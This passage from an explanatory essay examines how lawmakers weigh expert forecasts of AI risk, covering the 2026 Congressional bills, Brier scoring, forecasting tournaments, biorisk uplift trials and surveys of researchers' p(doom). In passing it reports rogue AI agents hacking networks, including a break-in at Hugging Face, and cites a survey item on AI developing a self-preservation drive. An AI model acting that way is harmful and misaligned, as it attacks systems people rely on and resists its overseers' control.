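Hawley and Blumenthal relied on events rather than researchers to judge the threat to computer networks. In a letter pressing for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI, they wrote that hacking by groups of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about that threat.

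Much of the rest of the debate was about China. Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI "because then we will lose our edge to China". This argument depends on at least three premises: that China would not slow down too, that a pause would make the United States lose its lead, and that losing it would be worse than the danger the pause was meant to reduce. Judging the first requires specialists in Chinese politics. AI researchers can help with the second by estimating how far behind Chinese models are. No field certifies people to judge the third, which is a choice between dangers.

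In 2023 the Lords had taken evidence on the first premise from Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He told them that Beijing had put the regulation of generative AI into "overdrive" to serve the Communist Party's objectives. This shows that China will restrict AI when its leaders see a political reason, but it is weak evidence that they would limit how powerful models become, as a pause would require.

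Johnson was also arguing against the kind of pause Sanders wanted, which few senators supported. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes bills that would require much less, including Hawley and Blumenthal's. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks. Another bill would require a "kill switch". None of these bills would stop development. According to Deseret News' *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026), Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, thought Congress could guard against the gravest threats without losing the lead. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, took a similar view.

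The remaining disputes were about who should hold power. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed about slowing down but disagreed about the bill. OpenAI backed the committee's bipartisan talks, while *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself.

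Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short session and other priorities. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

### Three explanations

Only a few lawmakers seem to have changed position when expert opinion or the evidence changed. This suggests that most were not simply following whichever experts convinced them. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI, and Newsom signed a law after his working group reported. But California's legislature and governor could hear from the same researchers in 2024 and still reached opposite decisions within weeks, and neither Trump nor Johnson changed position when company leaders also raised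 the alarm. Hawley and Blumenthal gained a new argument from the incidents, but they had written their bill the year before.

The citations fit well with the idea that lawmakers cite experts who share their existing views. Pelosi cited Li, Wiener cited Hinton and Bengio, and neither explained in those statements why the other side's researchers were wrong. The working group fits this idea less well. Newsom picked a prominent critic of SB 1047 to help lead it, but in its report the group accepted much of the bill's reasoning about evidence. Choosing like-minded experts evidently does not guarantee the advice a politician wants, particularly when the experts have to publish their reasons and respond to comments.

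Lawmakers may instead look for measures that make sense whichever forecast is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Strict limits on AI cost 50 and halve the chance of catastrophe, while disclosure duties cost 2 and cut that chance by a tenth. The expected cost under each measure is the cost of the measure plus the remaining chance of catastrophe times 1,000.

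| Measure | Chance of catastrophe 20% | Chance of catastrophe 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 10 |
| Disclosure duties | 182 | 11 |
| Strict limits | 150 | 55 |

A legislator who can't tell which forecast is right loses at most 32 by choosing disclosure, compared with 45 for strict limits and 50 for doing nothing, even though disclosure doesn't have the smallest loss in either column. Disclosure also produces evidence, a benefit the table leaves out. SB 53 and the working group's argument for acting under uncertainty both fit this pattern.

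The result depends on the size of the harm. If the catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm, disclosure can turn out 752 units worse than the best choice, while strict limits can turn out at most 8 units worse. Someone who fears extinction therefore has good reason to find SB 53 inadequate, even if they accept that the chance might be as low as 1 per cent.

Disclosure may also have survived in SB 53 because companies objected to it least, rather than because it made sense under either forecast. Outside audits help to distinguish these explanations. They too make sense under either forecast, since they would reassure the public about a safe model and expose a dangerous one, and the working group had favoured independent evaluation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

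## Do any experts forecast AI hazards better than others?

Legislators could choose more easily between disclosure rules and strict limits if one kind of expert had proved better than the others at forecasting what AI will do. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can get, and since 2022 researchers have been collecting track records on AI. They have mainly compared *domain experts*, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, with *superforecasters*, generalists chosen for a record of accurate probability forecasts on many subjects.

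### When people can learn to predict

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often choose a good plan without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had studied mistakes, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

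In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain clues reliably go with certain outcomes, and people must be able to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, using signs that were sometimes the opposite of those in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Political experts also do poorly at long-term forecasting, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced ones did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to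 the task than to the experts, since history is too complicated for anyone to forecast far ahead.

Later tournaments, in which Tetlock also took part, showed that some people are consistently better than others at forecasting political events. Most of the questions closed within about a year, and the forecasters learned their scores, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding.

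Shanteau (1992) noted in *Competence in experts* that researchers who admired experts tended to study fields such as physics, while those who distrusted experts tended to study fields such as clinical psychology. He listed astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges as skilled, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts as poor performers. People in the skilled professions mostly judge things rather than human behaviour, meet similar problems repeatedly, and find out whether they were right.

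Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think expertise is uneven within most professions. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

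Questions about frontier models span Shanteau's scale. Forecasting the next model's score on a standard test is probably nearest the good end, because scores have risen fairly steadily and forecasters learn the result within months. Forecasting how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory is harder, because measuring this takes a controlled experiment and researchers have run few. Whether somebody will use that help to attack people is a question for intelligence analysts, who are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. A catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so nobody has had feedback on forecasts of one.

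A researcher at an AI company can therefore be skilled at forecasting one thing and no better than anyone else at forecasting another. Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate, for example, combined a forecast about AI progress, on which he had years of feedback, with one about biological weapons, on which he had little. Such researchers may not notice where their skill ends. Kahneman suspected that professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks carry their confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late and ambiguous. Confidence depends more on the consistency of the evidence than on its quality, so a witness can become very sure from several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another.

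Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A warning about AI could instead prevent the outcome it predicts. If a government acts on the warning and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

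Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a witness who uses a stated formula may do better. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat human judges in 63, matched them in 65 and did worse in eight. But a formula needs many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither.

### Scoring a forecast

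The usual way to mark probability forecasts is the *Brier score*. A forecaster gives an event a probability *f* between 0 and 1. The outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is

(*f* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast whether a company will release a model by June, whether a bill will pass and whether a test will find a certain fault. Only the first happens. Ann gave the three events 90, 20 and 60 per cent, so her scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, an average of about 0.14. Ben gave them 70, 40 and 50 per cent, so his scores are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, an average of about 0.17. Ann did better overall because her average is lower, although her forecast for the test was the worst single one.

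Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. If Ann believes the probability is *p* but states *f*, she should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²,

which is lowest when *f* = *p*. A witness at a hearing faces no such penalty for shading a number up or down.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports scores of 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.145 for the median forecast of the general public on one set of real questions. The square roots of these scores give a typical miss of about 33 percentage points for the superforecasters and 38 for the public, so the questions were hard for both groups.

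*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) divides accuracy into calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if, say, events they call 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who says 10 per cent for every event, when a tenth of them happen, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. That is better than the superforecasters' score, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. Because a set full of unlikely events makes everyone look good, scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

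### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. In it, 89 domain experts and 80 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives both to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results.

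Four of those questions were about AI milestones. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Milestone | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects | 25 | 7.2 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5 | 20.1 |
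| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

The experts did much better than the superforecasters, but both groups did badly. If each milestone counts as a yes-or-no event, the Brier scores are about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, against 0.25 for someone who said 50 per cent each time. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than four, because they all depended on how quickly AI models improved after 2022.

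The experts' forecasts for climate technology were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the experts' lead on AI is weaker evidence of their insight than the table suggests.

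The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The two groups therefore had real skill, but specialist knowledge added little to it on average.

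Two very simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the recent trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. But assuming no change would have produced badly wrong forecasts of AI test scores.

The median forecast of a group was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical member's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. A committee would probably get a more accurate estimate from the median of a dozen competent people's forecasts than from one eminent scientist.

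Legislators would most like to know whether accurate forecasters worry more or less than others about catastrophe. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. The two may be unrelated, or 38 questions, answered by people of fairly similar skill, may have been too few to reveal a link. Either way, a committee cannot yet use a witness's accuracy on recent questions to judge whether to believe that witness's p(doom).

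Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about the long run, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

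### Two studies of biology

Forecasts about biological weapons raise a different difficulty, because the forecaster has to judge how much a capable model would help someone in a laboratory. In 2025 the same institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalist forecasters, about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

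Most participants expected models to pass that test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already passed it by April 2025. More than three-quarters of the specialists had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but few of them would have had much feedback on how fast AI improves.

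The specialists also thought precautions would remove most of the added danger. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is a judgement that no test can confirm, and later answers cast some doubt on it. The institute surveyed 77 forecasters after August 2025, when models had already matched the virologists, and the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. These were not the same respondents, and the definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But if people had thought that passing the test multiplied the risk by five, the estimate would probably have been higher.

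The later survey accompanied an eight-week randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory materials and very little instruction, and asked them to do three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into the cells. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards switched off. The difference between the two groups' results measures *uplift*, or how much better people do with AI than without it.

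Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the outcome, in per cent.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
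| Virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All respondents | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Almost everyone expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists were furthest off, although they knew the most about laboratory work. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

But their largest error was overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30 per cent to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the real rate, and predicted a smaller proportional gain from AI than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who have done these procedures for years forget how hard they were at first. Someone who teaches beginners would have had better feedback on this, and a committee that wants to know how far an amateur could get might do well to call one.

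The percentages correspond to about five people in the internet-only group and four in the AI group. If AI had doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial this small would often have failed to show it. The trial is much stronger evidence against the 27 per cent that the median respondent expected, because at that rate about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, and a result of four would have been close to impossible.

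The comparison between kinds of forecaster is weaker still. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order (superforecasters lowest, then biosecurity experts, then virologists) held in more than three-quarters of the samples, so the superforecasters' lead is likely but far from certain.

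Parry and colleagues also asked whether people who predicted the trial well held different views about outbreaks. The 15 most accurate respondents, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, gave a median risk of 0.18 per cent for 2028, compared with 0.3 per cent for all respondents. That difference is small relative to the spread of all the estimates, the middle half of which ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

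When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably, which had not happened after four months of argument in the 2022 tournament. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from people moving towards the group rather than from the trial results.

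### Test scores and practical help

Forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on tests, but overestimated how much the same models would help people do difficult hands-on laboratory work.

These errors are compatible if the tests leave out much of what makes the work hard. In a troubleshooting test, a specialist has already noticed the fault and described it. A beginner has to see that the cells look wrong, work out what to ask and act on the answer. Forecasters who knew the test scores may have assumed that beginners mostly lacked information.

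There is other evidence of the first error. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel of AI experts expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

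In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

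The evidence for the second error is a single trial that used models now more than a year old. Its forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to reach 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Both figures may be too low, since these groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

The gap between tests and practice is probably also smaller for work done entirely on a computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need laboratory skills. Legislators should therefore hesitate to apply the reassuring result about biology to hacking.

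### A standing panel of experts

The spring 2026 forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute has surveyed roughly every month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the panel resembles the witnesses a legislature might call.

Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 experts in four groups: highly cited computer scientists and people who wrote top-rated papers at leading AI conferences; economists who study technology; people who had helped build frontier models or worked at well-funded AI companies; and research staff at policy institutes. They added people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI and let participants recommend others. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 policy researchers, 76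 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

The respondents differed from the invited group. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worked on catastrophic risks, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of respondents. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and their main results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as company employees declining because they were especially worried or especially unworried.

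Forecasts by computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers differed little, and rarely by a statistically significant amount. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about 20. More than half the computer scientists and more than three-quarters of the economists were professors, so this is the best published comparison of academics with industry staff and policy researchers. It gives little support to the idea that professors are generally sceptical about AI and company staff generally enthusiastic.

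The comparison is less informative about frontier AI companies, because only 20 of the industry employees worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The heads of AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average expert on the panel gave a 23 per cent chance to a comparably rapid scenario by 2030. Similar forecasts also don't show that the groups are equally accurate. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare accuracy as the questions resolve, but few had resolved as of 2025.

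Individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10 per cent or less.

Superforecasters have been moving closer to the experts on how important AI is likely to be. In 2025 and 2026 the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts had also expected more from AI than the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament.

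### Forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, which closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters usually expect less from AI than the experts do, but they were slightly more worried about this kind of harm.

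The threshold is low enough that a single airliner crash caused by an AI system would meet it, so a legislator would be wrong to quote the 62 per cent as the chance of a catastrophe. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. Assuming slow AI progress to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the estimates were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. In the rapid case, experts put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15 per cent, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

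The panel's experts have tended to expect slower progress than has occurred, which is a reason to pay more attention to their rapid-progress figures than to their slow ones. It is not a reason to think the 5 or 10 per cent is accurate.

*Prioritizing risks from AI* reports very different estimates from a different method, a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For each of 18 kinds, the experts gave a chance of more than 10 per cent to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". If the 18 were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The panel, by contrast, gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, to an event that might kill only 50 people.

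Both estimates could be right if the 18 catastrophes nearly always happened together, or if intangible harm accounted for most of them. More probably, people who rate one risk at a time don't check whether their answers are consistent with each other. A committee could get an estimate of 25 per cent or 85 per cent from equally qualified people, depending on how it asked.

Precise wording helps with this but can exclude relevant events. The panel gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. People who had forecast strong government action within months may therefore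 lose points even though they were broadly right.

Most of this evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has a stake in showing that forecasting is useful. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on AI risk, helped to fund the panel. But the institute has published several results that reflect badly on superforecasters as well as experts, which is some reassurance.

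### Harms too rare to score

None of these studies tests anyone's ability to forecast a rare and very large harm. Years without a disaster do little to show which of two estimates of its risk is more accurate, whether the disaster is an epidemic or extinction. If one witness puts the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent, a senator who initially thought both estimates equally likely to be right would need about 190 years without such an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower figure by ten to one.

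Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about many rare events at once. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about ten should happen. If 50 happen, the forecaster clearly underestimates unlikely events. A committee could use such a test to check whether a witness handles small probabilities sensibly, but not whether the witness understands how AI might cause a disaster. A single mistaken belief about AI could distort every forecast the witness makes on that subject.

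Better general forecasters would not remove this limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the median superforecaster on a broad set of questions. Legislatures can therefore get competent forecasts on ordinary subjects cheaply. But those questions had answers within a short time, and a forecast of extinction by 2100 cannot be checked that soon.

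Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in predicting rare or unprecedented events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the field also has too few resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated its estimates are. The estimates also move a lot, which is one sign that the field is immature. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. Rewording the question can shift such dates by another 10 to 15 years.

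## Why do people with similar credentials disagree about AI risk?

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put it at 99 per cent. Nobody can yet tell which estimate is more accurate, but knowing why they differ would still help a legislature. If one side had never read the research, or was repeating an employer's view, a committee could give less weight to that side's witnesses.

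### Knowledge of the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments for AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people who had published a paper or worked for at least a year in machine learning, and 111 replied. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

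Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the figure for scalable oversight was 58 per cent. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

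People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. People familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

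Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about it, and someone who finds the first few arguments weak has a reason to stop.

A person's job can also produce both the knowledge and the worry. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably describe seven people. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, these seven averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. Suppose the seven also scored two standard deviations above everyone else on familiarity, as specialists might. Multiplying their share of the sample, everyone else's share and the two gaps in standard deviations gives

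0.08 × 0.92 × 1.43 × 2 ≈ 0.21.

Seven people could therefore produce nearly the whole correlation, even if familiarity made no difference among the rest.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Each of the 87 respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a Wired article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. If sceptics had merely lacked the arguments, Russell's text should have changed their minds more than the Wired article did. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and with so few people reading each one, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

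People can know an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, which is the standard example of instrumental convergence. The survey is still a useful warning to committees that someone who has published on machine learning may never have studied the argument senators want assessed.

### Employers

Experts may disagree because of who employs them, since every kind of witness has something to gain or lose. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for employers' influence in episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI from 364 guest appearances and label each one optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on up to three topics, such as jobs or human extinction, for a total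 of 3,215 labels.

Koçak and colleagues then estimated how the labels varied with a guest's occupation, gender and date of appearance. The table gives the percentages their coefficients imply for a male guest around the middle of the series.

| Guest | Optimistic | Neutral | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 29 | 20 | 51 |
| Industry leader | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Industry technical staff | 39 | 26 | 35 |

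Industry leaders were more optimistic and less pessimistic than academics, though the difference in pessimism was only marginally significant until the regression included controls for topic. Technical staff were significantly less pessimistic than academics but not significantly more optimistic.

These labels cover all of AI's effects, so a guest labelled pessimistic may not fear catastrophe. The models labelled one remark by the roboticist Sergey Levine optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability, because Levine thought current risks came more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from overly capable systems. The word "academic" also covers varied credentials, since Fridman has interviewed people as far from computer science as the economist Paul Krugman. The regression can't show whether working at a company makes people optimistic or whether optimists are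 more likely to join companies.

Anonymous surveys show a smaller gap between industry and academic experts than public statements do. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, industry employees and computer scientists made similar forecasts. In Field's survey, the industry respondents, apparently 14 of them, averaged 3.57 on whether people overstate the risks, close to the academics' 3.27 and far from the safety researchers' 1.57. Perhaps employers affect what people say in public more than what they believe. If so, legislators should worry about this more than researchers do, because testimony is public rather than anonymous.

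### Who counts as an expert

In Field's survey, the largest gap was between people who work on AI safety and everyone else, so a survey's result depends heavily on how many safety specialists it includes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how its 272 experts were chosen. Those experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

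Experts could qualify with two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI research laboratory or policy think tank, or a university post focused on AI risk or governance. They could also qualify with three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those who gave an affiliation, 45 per cent worked at universities and 4 per cent (nine people) at frontier AI companies.

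The panel looks academic, but nearly all its members had worked on AI risk for at least two years. A think-tank analyst could have qualified, but a machine learning professor who had never worked on risk would not have. The experts rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so 120 people judged dangerous AI capabilities and 34 judged environmental harm. Some members had volunteered. Saeri et al. invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 members presumably came through an open form or professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than experts in general.

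Choosing panel members by a different rule could change the headline finding. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent. If machine-learning researchers outside the risk field put it at 5 per cent (an invented figure), a panel with three of them for every risk specialist would average about 9 per cent, below the 10 per cent line. Choosing people for their forecasting record would probably lower the estimates further. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

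Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that selection inflates all these risk estimates. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can easily come to believe that AI could end it. They describe the safety community as an echo chamber in which a high p(doom) signals commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so forecasters are not a neutral group either.

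People who think a hazard is unimportant rarely spend their careers studying it, whether the hazard is earthquakes, epidemics or AI. This selection alone doesn't discredit a field, and nobody dismisses seismologists because of it. But earthquakes happen often enough to correct seismologists who exaggerate, and AI catastrophes don't. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about election forecasters, whose bias would show after a few elections.

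Selection can also make the staff of AI companies more optimistic, because people who consider frontier AI too dangerous may refuse to build it. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, correcting for the overrepresentation of people with ties to effective altruism hardly changed the main results. But most of those results concerned AI progress, and selection probably matters more for forecasts of catastrophe.

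### General outlook

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism recommended the specialists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried specialist spent 31.

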